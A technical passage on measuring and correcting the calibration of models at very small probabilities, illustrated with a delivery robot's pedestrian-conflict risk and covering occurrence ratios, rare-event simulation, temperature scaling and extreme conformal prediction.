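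The new models underestimated the probability of most of the test sentences, and the underestimate was larger for rarer sentences. After about five passes through the data, one of the models reached almost exactly the right probabilities for its training sentences, rare and common alike. Training on 30 million sentences at first reduced the error on unseen sentences, but the improvement levelled off before the error disappeared.

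Part of this result was inevitable, because any imperfect model will underestimate, on average, the log-probability of test cases drawn from the true distribution. The average difference between the model's log-probability and the true one equals minus the model's excess log loss, and excess log loss is never negative. The more informative findings are that the error grew with rarity and that the missing probability had not gone to common sentences. The models instead overestimated the probability of sentences that their source would hardly ever produce, which LeBrun and colleagues made by swapping, deleting, inserting and substituting words at random. The equivalent in a pedestrian forecast would be too little probability for a stumble off the kerb and too much for a movement that no human body could make.

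The experiment has limits even as evidence about language. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial source probably has less structure than real language. It was also the same kind of model as some of the learners, which should have made it easier to copy. For both reasons, the errors could be larger on real data. The models, GPT-2 networks and an older recurrent design, were also far smaller than current systems.

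Later work has found calibration errors in stronger language models, but it tests somewhat different things. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models prompts that fixed the right probabilities, such as a description of a fair coin or a pair of dice. Even the best models tested were poorly calibrated, and their probabilities shifted with irrelevant details such as word order. Those outcomes were common, so a shortage of rare events can't explain the errors.

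*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares methods for estimating the very small probability that a language model will produce a particular rare output. One method, QLD, overestimated these probabilities, most of all for the rarest outputs. The paper traces some severe underestimates to an assumed distribution whose tails didn't match those of the network's internal values, which is the same kind of error as using a Gaussian for Student-t data.

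*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) offers a reason why larger datasets help so slowly. Suppose the $i$-th most common item has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, as is roughly true of words. A larger dataset then contains more examples of known items, but also new items that appear only once. The share of these one-off items in the data falls roughly as $m^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$ for a dataset of size $m$. With $\alpha=1.5$, ten times as much data cuts this share only by about half. If the situations that robots encounter on pavements follow a similar law, a fleet could record ten times as many encounters and still have only one example of many of the situations it needs to judge.

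## Measuring error at small probabilities

An assessor can check whether a model understates a small risk by counting the rare events and comparing the count with the model's prediction. The model's average loss doesn't reveal this error, and the most common summary of calibration is little better. Because counting rare events takes a lot of data, researchers have also developed ways to produce them in simulation.

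### Why the usual summary misses the error

Most papers report expected calibration error. For a model that outputs a probability $\hat p(X)$ for an event, with $Y=1$ if the event happens and $Y=0$ if not, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines it as

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \hat p(X)]-\hat p(X)\,\big|\,\Big].$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between a predicted probability and how often the event occurs among the cases given that probability. Since a network rarely outputs exactly the same number twice, researchers sort the cases into bins of similar probability, usually 10 to 20. They take the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin.

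The gap is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't be large when both are small. If the delivery robot's model outputs $10^{-6}$ for every encounter and the true risk is always $10^{-5}$, the expected calibration error is $9\times10^{-6}$. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this among the measure's weaknesses and gives the example of a model that predicts 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01.

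Binning can hide large relative errors at small probabilities. With ten bins of equal width, the first covers predictions from 0 to 0.1, which includes almost every encounter the robot will have. Suppose the model outputs $10^{-6}$ for half of them, where the true risk is $10^{-5}$, and $1.1\times10^{-5}$ for the other half, where the true risk is $2\times10^{-6}$. The mean prediction and the mean true risk are both $6\times10^{-6}$, so the binned error is zero apart from sampling noise.

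Some of the variants in the review don't help either. Maximum calibration error, which the review suggests for safety-critical uses, reports the worst bin instead of the average, but it is still only $9\times10^{-6}$ for the robot's tenfold error. Another variant, meant for classifiers with many classes, ignores predictions below a cutoff, usually 0.01, which would exclude almost every conflict probability the robot computes.

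*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) gives an idea of the scale of error researchers normally work with. It reports on networks trained to predict, from recent camera images, the probability that a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, or a small physical car would still be safe some steps later. Across eight network designs and three prediction horizons for each machine, expected calibration error ranged from 0.0012 to 0.7393 before recalibration and from 0.0002 to 0.2354 after it. The smallest of these figures is 22 times the robot's error, which would round to 0.0000 in the paper's table.

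Those figures suit the problem Mao and colleagues studied, because unsafe outcomes were common in it. They chose their test systems partly because real driving datasets contain few safety violations, and they resampled the training data until half the cases were unsafe. When unsafe outcomes are rare, however, a model with an excellent expected calibration error of 0.0002 could still understate a risk by a factor of 200, by outputting $10^{-6}$ where the truth is $2\times10^{-4}$.

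### Counting events against predictions

Error at small probabilities is easier to see as a ratio than as a difference. The assessor takes encounters that come from the same conditions as the training data but were not used to train or adjust the model. The assessor then bins them by predicted probability on a logarithmic scale, for example from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ and from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$. The expected number of conflicts in a bin is the sum of its predicted probabilities. The occurrence ratio is the observed number divided by the expected number, and a ratio above 1 means that the model understates the risk.

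Suppose one bin holds 2 million encounters with a mean predicted conflict probability of $10^{-5}$. The expected number of conflicts is 20 and the records contain 60, so the occurrence ratio is 3.0.

The assessor also needs to know how much of this could be luck. If the encounters are independent and each risk is small, the number of conflicts very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, in which a count of $k$ has probability $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$ when the average count is $\lambda$. The exact 95% interval for $\lambda$ after observing $O$ conflicts runs from $\lambda_L$ to $\lambda_U$, where

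$$\sum_{k=O}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\lambda_L}\lambda_L^k}{k!}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{O}\frac{e^{-\lambda_U}\lambda_U^k}{k!}=0.025.$$

The lower limit is the mean count at which observing this many conflicts or more has a probability of 1 in 40, and the upper limit is the mean count at which observing this many or fewer has that probability. For 60 conflicts, the limits are 45.8 and 77.2. Dividing them by the 20 conflicts expected gives an interval of about 2.3 to 3.9 for the occurrence ratio. The model therefore understates the risk in this bin by at least a factor of two, even though the bin's calibration gap is only $2\times10^{-5}$.

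The next table applies the method to the robot's tenfold error, with a stated risk of $10^{-6}$ and a true risk of $10^{-5}$. It assumes that the observed count equals its true average.

| Held-out encounters | Conflicts expected by the model | Conflicts observed | Occurrence ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 to 56 |
| 1 million | 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18 |
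| 10 million | 10 | 100 | 10 | 8.1 to 12 |

With 100,000 encounters, the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with a perfectly calibrated model. A million encounters are enough to detect the error. Showing that a model is well calibrated takes more data than detecting an error this large. If the stated risk of $10^{-6}$ is correct and the count again equals its average, the assessor needs 8 million encounters, with eight conflicts among them, before the interval rules out a true risk of twice the stated one.

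The interval is too narrow if conflicts come in clusters. One badly placed skip might force people into the robot's path five times in an afternoon, and those five conflicts carry little more information than one. An assessor can allow for this by resampling whole days or whole streets instead of single encounters.

A ratio near 1 can also hide errors that cancel within a bin, so the assessor should repeat the count for groups that might differ. The earlier example model assigns every encounter a risk of $10^{-5}$, so it predicts 100 conflicts in 10 million encounters, and on average 100 happen. In the 100,000 encounters where the person moves unusually, it predicts 1 conflict and about 50 happen, a ratio of 50 with an interval from 37 to 66. The ratio for the other encounters is about 0.5. The assessor can make this comparison only if the encounter records include how the person moved.

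### When no conflicts have happened

A count of zero also carries information. If the true risk per encounter is $p$, the probability of $n$ encounters without a conflict is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ for small $p$. To reject a given value of $p$ with 95% confidence, the assessor needs this probability to be 0.05 or less:

$$e^{-np}\le 0.05\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad np\ \ge\ \ln 20\approx 3.0.$$

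After $n$ encounters without a conflict, the assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the risk is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support the robot's target of $10^{-6}$, the fleet needs about 3 million encounters without a conflict, which takes between three and four months of operation. If one conflict occurs, the total required rises to about 4.7 million encounters. The same calculation applies when regulators measure exposure in miles driven or hours flown.

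A robot that only just meets its target is unlikely to pass the test. If its true risk is exactly $10^{-6}$, it has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million encounters without a conflict, while a robot that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. A company that wants to pass on the first attempt therefore needs a robot much safer than the target, or a longer test that allows for a few conflicts.

### How often and how bad

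A planner may rely on forecasts of how severe an outcome will be, such as how far a person will stray from the predicted path, as well as forecasts of whether a conflict will happen. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) defines what it means for forecasts of severity to be calibrated for extreme outcomes. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $F$ the forecast distribution, so that $1-F(t)$ is the forecast probability that $Y$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The paper's main definition reduces to two conditions, which must hold in the limit as $t$ approaches the largest possible outcome.

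The occurrence condition is that forecasts give the right frequency of exceedances on average:

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(Y>t)}{\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)]}\to 1.$$

With real data, the left-hand side is the occurrence ratio for the event $Y>t$. The severity condition concerns only the cases that exceed the threshold. For each of them, the assessor computes

$$Z=\frac{F(Y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)},$$

which is the share of the forecast's tail beyond $t$ that lies below the actual outcome. If $Z=0.9$, the forecast gave only a 10% chance of anything worse, once the threshold had been passed. The condition is that $Z$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one exceedance in ten should have a $Z$ above 0.9. If three in ten do, the forecasts understate how bad the extreme cases get.

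A forecast can meet the severity condition and fail the occurrence condition. If it gives every distance beyond one metre a tenth of its true probability, it correctly predicts how far people go once they have strayed a metre, but its occurrence ratio is 10.

Allen and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with a "misinformed forecaster". Each outcome follows an exponential distribution with its own rate $\Delta_1$, and a low rate makes large outcomes more likely. The forecaster also predicts an exponential distribution, but its rate $\Delta_2$ is drawn independently from the same distribution as $\Delta_1$. Averaged over many cases, the forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is exactly right, so the occurrence ratio is always 1. But extreme outcomes mostly come from cases where $\Delta_1$ is very low, and in those cases $\Delta_2$ is usually much higher. The forecaster therefore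 greatly underestimates how far the outcome will exceed the threshold, and $Z$ approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

A pedestrian model would behave this way if it correctly estimated the share of people who walk erratically but misidentified which ones do. Sorting the cases by predicted probability would also reveal the error, because the occurrence ratio would be below 1 where the predicted risk was high and above 1 where it was low.

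Allen and colleagues applied their tests to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, using 81,548 pairs of forecast and measurement. The forecasts came from 51 runs of a physics-based weather model. They compared the raw runs, a smoothed version, and two statistical corrections, one of which converted the runs into a logistic distribution and the other into a generalised extreme value distribution.

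Both corrections made the forecasts much more reliable overall, and the logistic one did about 1% better on a standard proper scoring rule, but its tail was far too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, which roughly 1% and 0.5% of earlier measurements exceeded, the logistic version failed the tests for both occurrence and severity with p-values of practically zero, as did the raw and smoothed forecasts. A forecaster who chose by average score would have picked the version that was worse for heavy rain. Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve this, by extending Brehmer and Strokorb's negative result to that case.

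They conclude that the extreme value version was calibrated in the tail, but the evidence is mixed. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. The tests assume independent cases, but heavy rain often falls on neighbouring stations on the same day, so the low p-values probably overstate the evidence against the forecasts. About 400 cases would exceed even the highest threshold, whereas a dataset of this size would contain, on average, less than one event with a probability of $10^{-5}$.

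*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) uses the occurrence ratio to assess forecasts of temperatures above the 1979–2017 record for the place, month and hour. For forecasts three days ahead, the ratio was about 0.97 for WeatherNext2, a learned model, and 1.48 for a physics-based ensemble, which predicted too few records. A Gaussian correction lowered the ensemble's ratio to 0.72, which means it then predicted too many. Learned models can therefore be well calibrated on extremes when there is enough data, and a Gaussian tail can be too heavy as well as too light.

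Wessel and colleagues fixed their thresholds before seeing the outcomes. If an assessor instead tests models only on encounters that ended in conflict, a model that always predicts a conflict will look best.

They also found that which events counted as record-breaking depended on the source of the measurements. Two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained 622,799 and 795,818 record-breaking cases, and only 317,268 were in both. The ranking of the forecasting systems changed with the choice of reconstruction. For the robot, reviewers may disagree about whether a pedestrian dodged or just changed direction. If a looser rule doubles the number of conflicts, it doubles the occurrence ratio too, so the assessor has to use the rule that defined a conflict in training.

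An assessor who finds that a model is poorly calibrated in the tail can give the measurement to the developer. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding it to the training loss.

### A more sensitive loss

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, needed a way to score estimates of very small probabilities. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$ is

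$$D(p,q)=\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the stated one, so a tenfold error gets the same penalty at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. Understating a risk tenfold gives a loss of $10-2.30-1=6.7$, and overstating it tenfold gives 1.4. Stating 0.49 instead of 0.50 gives 0.0002. Under the log loss, the penalty for that one-point error was about 14 times as large as the penalty for the robot's tenfold error, but under the Itakura–Saito loss it is less than 1/30,000 as large.

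This makes it a good choice when the true probability is known, but an assessor with real records knows only whether each encounter ended in a conflict. The corresponding score for a single encounter, with $y=1$ for a conflict and $y=0$ otherwise, is $\ln q+y/q$. Its expected value exceeds the best possible by exactly $D(p,q)$, so it is a proper scoring rule. For $n$ encounters with the same stated risk $q$ and $k$ conflicts, the total is

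$$n\ln q+\frac{k}{q},$$

which is lowest at $q=k/n$. The log loss is lowest at the same point. The choice of loss changes the penalty for being wrong, but both losses point to the observed frequency.

If the data contain no conflicts, the total keeps falling as $q$ approaches zero, just as the log loss does. A single conflict adds a million to the score of a model that assigned it a probability of $10^{-6}$. The loss amplifies the effect of rare events, including their noise, and it can't make up for events that are missing from the data.

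### Making rare events happen in simulation

An assessor can get more events from a simulator. For example, the assessor could take encounters to which the model assigned a risk of about $10^{-6}$, simulate many possible continuations of each, and compare the simulated conflict rate with the model's estimate. But if the true rate is $10^{-5}$, ordinary simulation produces only one conflict per 100,000 runs on average.

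Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese (2023) set out the mathematics. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ under the original distribution, $q(x)$ its probability under the altered one, and $A$ the set of scenarios that end in a conflict. The assessor draws $n$ scenarios from $q$ and computes

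$$\hat c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[x_i\in A]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If the altered simulator produces a scenario 5,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence gets a weight of 1/5,000. The average of $\hat c$ over repeated experiments then equals the original conflict probability, provided that $q$ can produce every conflict scenario that $p$ can.

Suppose conflicts in the simulator happen only when a person stumbles towards the robot. One person in 10,000 stumbles, and one stumble in ten ends in a conflict, so the risk is $10^{-5}$. The assessor changes the simulator so that half of all people stumble, and runs it 10,000 times. About 5,000 runs contain a stumble and about 500 end in a conflict. Each conflict has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, so the estimate is $500\times0.0002/10{,}000=10^{-5}$, with a standard error of about 4%. Ordinary simulation would need about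 50 million runs to produce as many conflicts.

The ideal altered distribution contains only conflict scenarios, in their original proportions. Each run would then have a weight of exactly $c$, the true probability of a conflict, so a single run would be enough to determine $c$. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing $c$, so Gibson and colleagues train a generative network to approximate it.

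A poor choice of $q$ can give a wrong estimate that looks precise. If children also run out from behind parked vans, but the assessor has made only stumbles more common, 10,000 runs will probably include no child running out. The estimate will then leave out that part of the risk, and the standard error calculated from the runs will not reflect the omission.

Multilevel splitting doesn't require the assessor to know in advance which conditions are dangerous. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to a conflict, such as the smallest gap between the robot and the person. The procedure, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* describes in general form, would go like this for the robot:

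1. Simulate 1,000 encounters and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Find the gap that the closest 10% came within, keep those 100 encounters, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy slightly at random, accepting changes in a way that preserves the original distribution among encounters within that gap.
4. Repeat with a smaller gap each time, until the encounters that remain are conflicts.
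5. Multiply together the fractions kept in each round.

The last step works because the probability of a conflict is a product of conditional probabilities. With levels $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K$ for the score $s$, where $L_0=-\infty$ and reaching $L_K$ means a conflict,

$$\mathbb{P}(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{P}(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

Five rounds that each keep 10% of the encounters give a probability of $0.1^5=10^{-5}$. Each round only requires estimating a probability of 0.1, which is easy with 1,000 encounters.

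Splitting is unreliable if the score predicts danger poorly. If most conflicts begin as wide, comfortable passes in which someone trips at the last moment, the early rounds may discard the encounters that small changes could have turned into conflicts.

### Testing the methods against known answers

Wu and Hilton tested several such methods on three small language models, where they could find the true probabilities by brute force. The rare event was that a random input would make the model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each of eight distributions. For each pairing of model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method then had a budget of $2^{16}$ (65,536) model calls, usually too few for ordinary sampling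 to produce a given event even once.

They compared two forms of importance sampling with two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values. One form of importance sampling made certain input tokens more common, treating each position separately. The other changed whole inputs step by step, so it could also find combinations of tokens that mattered together. One extrapolation method, QLD, split the model's final internal values into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if the parts were independent. The other essentially fitted a Gaussian to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

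Both forms of importance sampling beat both extrapolation methods on the Itakura–Saito loss. The position-by-position form did better on smaller models and the step-by-step form on larger ones. QLD came third, and the Gaussian method was barely better than giving the same optimal guess for every token.

The comparison improved the methods' estimates using information that a safety assessor wouldn't have. The methods often returned estimates of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

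*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, the follow-up from July 2026, removed this adjustment by using a loss that stays finite at zero. It also added a method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal values. Importance sampling often found no inputs that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting had the lowest loss for two of the models and roughly tied with QLD for the third. When the loss penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better than splitting because it tends to overestimate. QLD could therefore be the safer choice for a chance constraint, where underestimates are the dangerous error, even when it is less accurate.

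The brute-force probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of $10^{-9}$ should appear about four times in $2^{32}$ inputs, and the follow-up reports a relative standard error of about 48%. By the exact Poisson method, four appearances are compatible with probabilities from $2.5\times10^{-10}$ to $2.4\times10^{-9}$. This uncertainty is much smaller than most of the methods' errors, but it limits how finely the methods can be ranked on the rarest events.

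### An error in the simulator becomes an error in the answer

All these methods estimate a rate under an assumed distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton drew every token independently, which makes the probabilities easy to compute but produces inputs that don't resemble real text. The splitting method in the follow-up sampled internal values from a fitted distribution, and according to the paper, the resulting estimates are not certified bounds on behaviour in actual use.

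The simulator defines the assumed distribution for the robot. Suppose that one person in 1,000 stumbles on real pavements, but the simulator uses a rate of one in 10,000. The weight of each simulated conflict is proportional to the simulator's stumbling rate, so the estimate will be $10^{-5}$ when the true risk is $10^{-4}$. The standard error will still be about 4%, and more runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong estimate. If the simulator contains no driverless street-sweepers, the estimated risk from them is zero.

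Assessors can reduce the problem by taking as much as possible from real records. Stumbles are far more common than conflicts, so if the rate is one in 10,000, the fleet should record about 1,000 of them in 10 million encounters, enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent. Assessors then need the simulator only for the probability that the robot fails to avoid a person who stumbles. They can partly check that probability by comparing how often the robot comes within half a metre of a stumbling person in simulation and on the street. Agreement would be evidence that the simulator gets close passes right, though people may react differently in the last few centimetres, and the records contain almost no passes that close.

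## Correcting small probabilities, and the data this takes

An engineer who finds that a model's estimates of small risks are wrong can correct the estimates after training or train the model differently. Corrections after training need fewer resources and work with almost any model, but the most familiar ones do very little to improve an estimate of a one-in-a-million risk.

### Rescaling the probabilities

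A classifier computes a score for each possible outcome and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by a single number, the temperature $T$, before the conversion. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_k'=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. The engineer chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a calibration set, which is data kept out of training and used to check or adjust the model's probabilities. The method assumes that one number can correct all the model's outputs.

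Suppose the delivery robot's model gives a 0.7 probability that a person walks on, 0.3 that they slow down and $10^{-6}$ that they come into conflict with the robot. The first two are right, but the true probability of conflict is $10^{-5}$. A temperature of 1.2 would raise the model's conflict probability to $9\times10^{-6}$, which is nearly correct. It would also lower the 0.7 to 0.67, which increases the average log loss about 150 times as much as the better conflict probability reduces it. Even with unlimited calibration data, the temperature with the lowest average log loss is about 1.0008, which raises the conflict probability by only 1%.

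Fitting the temperature to the common outcomes can also move the conflict risk further from its true value. If the model outputs 0.65 and 0.35 when the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, it is underconfident, and the best temperature is about 0.73. This temperature corrects the two common probabilities but lowers the conflict risk from $10^{-6}$ to about $8\times10^{-9}$, less than a thousandth of the true value.

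Isotonic regression is more flexible and assumes only that the model ranks encounters correctly by risk. The engineer sorts the calibration encounters by predicted conflict risk and fits a step-shaped curve that never falls as the predicted risk rises. The corrected risk on each step is the fraction of encounters there that led to a conflict.

The curve is therefore zero below the lowest stated risk at which a conflict occurred. Suppose a calibration set of a million encounters contains ten conflicts, all of them in the half with the higher stated risks. Isotonic regression then assigns a risk of zero to the lower half, and a risk of zero satisfies any chance constraint. By the rule of three, 500,000 encounters without a conflict show only that the risk is below $6\times10^{-6}$, six times the robot's limit.

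A cruder correction is to multiply every predicted conflict risk by the occurrence ratio. If the model predicted 10 conflicts and 100 occurred, the engineer would multiply by 10, or by 12 to allow for sampling error. This works if the model is wrong by the same factor everywhere. It doesn't help if the model's average is right but it underestimates the risk from people who move unusually. The engineer also needs new encounters to check the result, because the correction was chosen to make the model match the old count.

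### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a region around each forecast, with a guaranteed average rate of coverage, instead of correcting the probabilities themselves. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, an engineer with a pedestrian forecaster would do the following:

1. Keep $n$ recorded encounters out of training.
2. For each one, measure the largest distance between the person's predicted and actual positions at any step of the forecast.
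3. Choose an allowed miss rate $\alpha$ and compute $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, rounding up to a whole number.
4. Sort the distances and take the $k$-th smallest as the radius.
5. In each new encounter, draw a circle of that radius around every predicted position and keep the robot out of the circles.

The guarantee assumes that the new encounter comes from the same distribution as the calibration encounters. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all the errors are sorted together. The probability that it is among the $k$ smallest is at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. With 99 calibration encounters and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest error, and a new person leaves the circles with probability at most 0.1.

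The argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how good the forecaster is, though a poor forecaster gets a larger radius. The engineer can also divide each error by the model's predicted spread, so that the circles grow when the forecast is less certain. A conflict requires a miss, so keeping the miss rate below $10^{-6}$ also keeps the conflict rate below it, as long as people move as they did in the calibration encounters. The calibration set therefore doesn't have to contain any conflicts.

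A small $\alpha$ requires many calibration encounters. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(n+1)$, then $k$ is $n+1$, but the calibration set has only $n$ errors, so the radius is infinite by convention. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that an infinite region meets the coverage target but has no practical use. For the robot's limit of $10^{-6}$, the engineer needs at least 999,999 calibration encounters, about five weeks of the fleet's operation. With that minimum, the radius is the largest error in the set, so one person's sudden leap can determine the size of every circle.

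### What the guarantee averages over

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one, and its true miss rate may be higher than the target. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the coverage $C$ of a region built from one calibration set follows a beta distribution:

$$C\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give an example with 100 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 10% give coverage below 86%.

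The true miss rate varies much more, relative to the allowed rate, when the radius is the largest calibration error. Then $k=n$, and the true miss rate exceeds a value $m$ with probability $(1-m)^n$, the formula behind the rule of three. With 999,999 encounters, the miss rate exceeds $10^{-6}$ for about 37% of calibration sets and $3\times10^{-6}$ for about 5%, because those sets happened to contain no very large errors.

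Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a stricter rule for choosing $k$, under which the coverage of a single region is at least a set minimum with a stated confidence. With 100 cases, 90% minimum coverage and 95% confidence, the radius is the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st. For the robot, 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $10^{-6}$ requires about 3 million encounters.

The guarantee also averages over situations. If one encounter in a hundred involves a person who moves unusually, and these people leave the circles in one of every 10,000 such encounters while nobody else ever does, the average miss rate is exactly $10^{-6}$. This meets the target, but people who move unusually face a hundred times the allowed rate. Pasche and colleagues note that coverage in every individual situation generally cannot be guaranteed without further assumptions, and that how close a region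 comes to it depends on how good the underlying model is.

When errors differ across the input space, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for groups chosen in advance. Each group then needs its own full calibration set. The fleet meets 100,000 unusual walkers a year, so collecting 999,999 encounters with them would take ten years.

### A use in motion planning

Published applications of conformal prediction to control use much larger miss rates. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) consider a robot whose planner relies on an inaccurate model of the robot's motion. For each of 100 calibration problems with different obstacles and goals, they ran ten planned control sequences in a simulation of the true system and recorded the largest distance between the predicted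 and actual states. They then used conformal prediction to turn the 100 distances into a single radius. The planner treats every obstacle as larger, and the goal as smaller, by that radius.

The tests covered target probabilities from 30% to 90%. One test simulated a four-rotor drone flying with random disturbances, with a neural network as its motion model. The drone completed about 80% of its planned tasks at the 30% target and all of them at the 90% target. Without the added margin, the same planner completed about 55%. In another test, a simulated car moved 5% to 20% more slowly than its model predicted, and the margin again improved the completion rate.

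These rates cover only the problems for which the planner found a plan. A larger radius leaves less free space, so the planner found fewer plans as the target rose, although it still found one for most problems. The proof limits failures as a share of all problems, including those without a plan. If the planner returned plans for only half of the problems, failures among those plans could be twice as common as the target allows.

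The proof also needs the largest deviation over every control sequence that would solve a problem under the inaccurate model. Checking every sequence is generally intractable, so Natraj and colleagues approximated this maximum with ten. They also stress that the probability applies to the whole distribution of planning problems, not to each task. With 100 calibration problems, the highest target that gives a finite radius is about 99%. That leaves a 1% chance of failure, which is 10,000 times the robot's limit of $10^{-6}$.

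### Extrapolating beyond the largest error

Pasche and colleagues developed extreme conformal prediction for miss rates that are too small for the calibration set. Instead of reading the radius off the sorted errors, they fit a curve to the largest errors and extend it. The curve is the generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory, the statistics of rare and extreme outcomes, identifies as the limiting shape of the tail for most familiar distributions. Above a high threshold $u$, the probability that an error $S$ exceeds $y$ is approximately

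$$\mathbb{P}(S>y)\approx\phi\left(1+\xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\phi$ is the share of errors above the threshold, $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative $\xi$ means that errors have a maximum size. Solving for the error that only a share $\alpha$ of cases exceed gives the radius:

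$$q_\alpha=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\phi}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

The radius depends heavily on $\xi$. Suppose the engineer has 10,000 calibration encounters, 5% of the errors exceed 0.5 metres, and the fitted scale is 0.1 metres. The table shows the radius for a miss rate of $10^{-6}$.

| Shape $\xi$ | Radius in metres |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 |

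With 500 errors above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.05. If the estimate is 0.1, the data are compatible with values from about 0 to 0.2, and so with radii from 1.6 to 4.4 metres, even before allowing for uncertainty in the scale. A robot could pass most people with the smaller radius but would be stuck on almost any pavement with the larger one.

Pasche and colleagues allow for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the radius instead of the best estimate. They divide the allowed miss rate between the chance that the interval misses the true quantile and the chance that an error exceeds that quantile. If the interval has its stated coverage, the resulting region meets the target on average.

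The researchers tested the method in simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and miss rates from $10^{-3}$ down to $10^{-5}$. For most of these combinations, ordinary conformal prediction gives an infinite region. The simple estimate from the fitted curve often missed too many cases when the calibration set was small. The most cautious interval, which uses the profile likelihood, met the target in every scenario except one with a miss rate of $10^{-5}$ and forecasts from a neural network, where it fell slightly short. With 1,000 cases and a target miss rate of $10^{-5}$, the software had numerical trouble in 85% of runs, and the researchers recommend another type of interval when this happens. With Gaussian errors, the regions were larger than necessary.

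The method also worked well on real floods. Pasche and colleagues forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern from rainfall and upstream flow over the previous ten days. They trained several models on data from 1939 to 1951, calibrated them on the next ten years and tested them on the following 38. To allow for the seasons, they gave more weight to calibration days from the same time of year as the forecast. At confidence levels of 99.9% and 99.99%, the extreme method gave finite limits that the river exceeded no more often than intended, with every model. The models' original limits were mostly exceeded too often. Ordinary conformal prediction gave infinite limits at the two highest levels in the study.

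The evidence at 99.99% is thin, because a correct limit would be exceeded only 1.4 times on average in 38 years. A limit with twice the allowed miss rate would have a 23% chance of being exceeded once or never. Before the seasonal weighting, ten years of daily data are enough for ordinary conformal prediction down to a miss rate of about 1 in 3,650, so the study extrapolated by a factor of less than three. Reaching a miss rate of $10^{-6}$ from 10,000 encounters would require extrapolating by a factor of 100. The researchers also left out the years after 1999 because of a major distribution shift.

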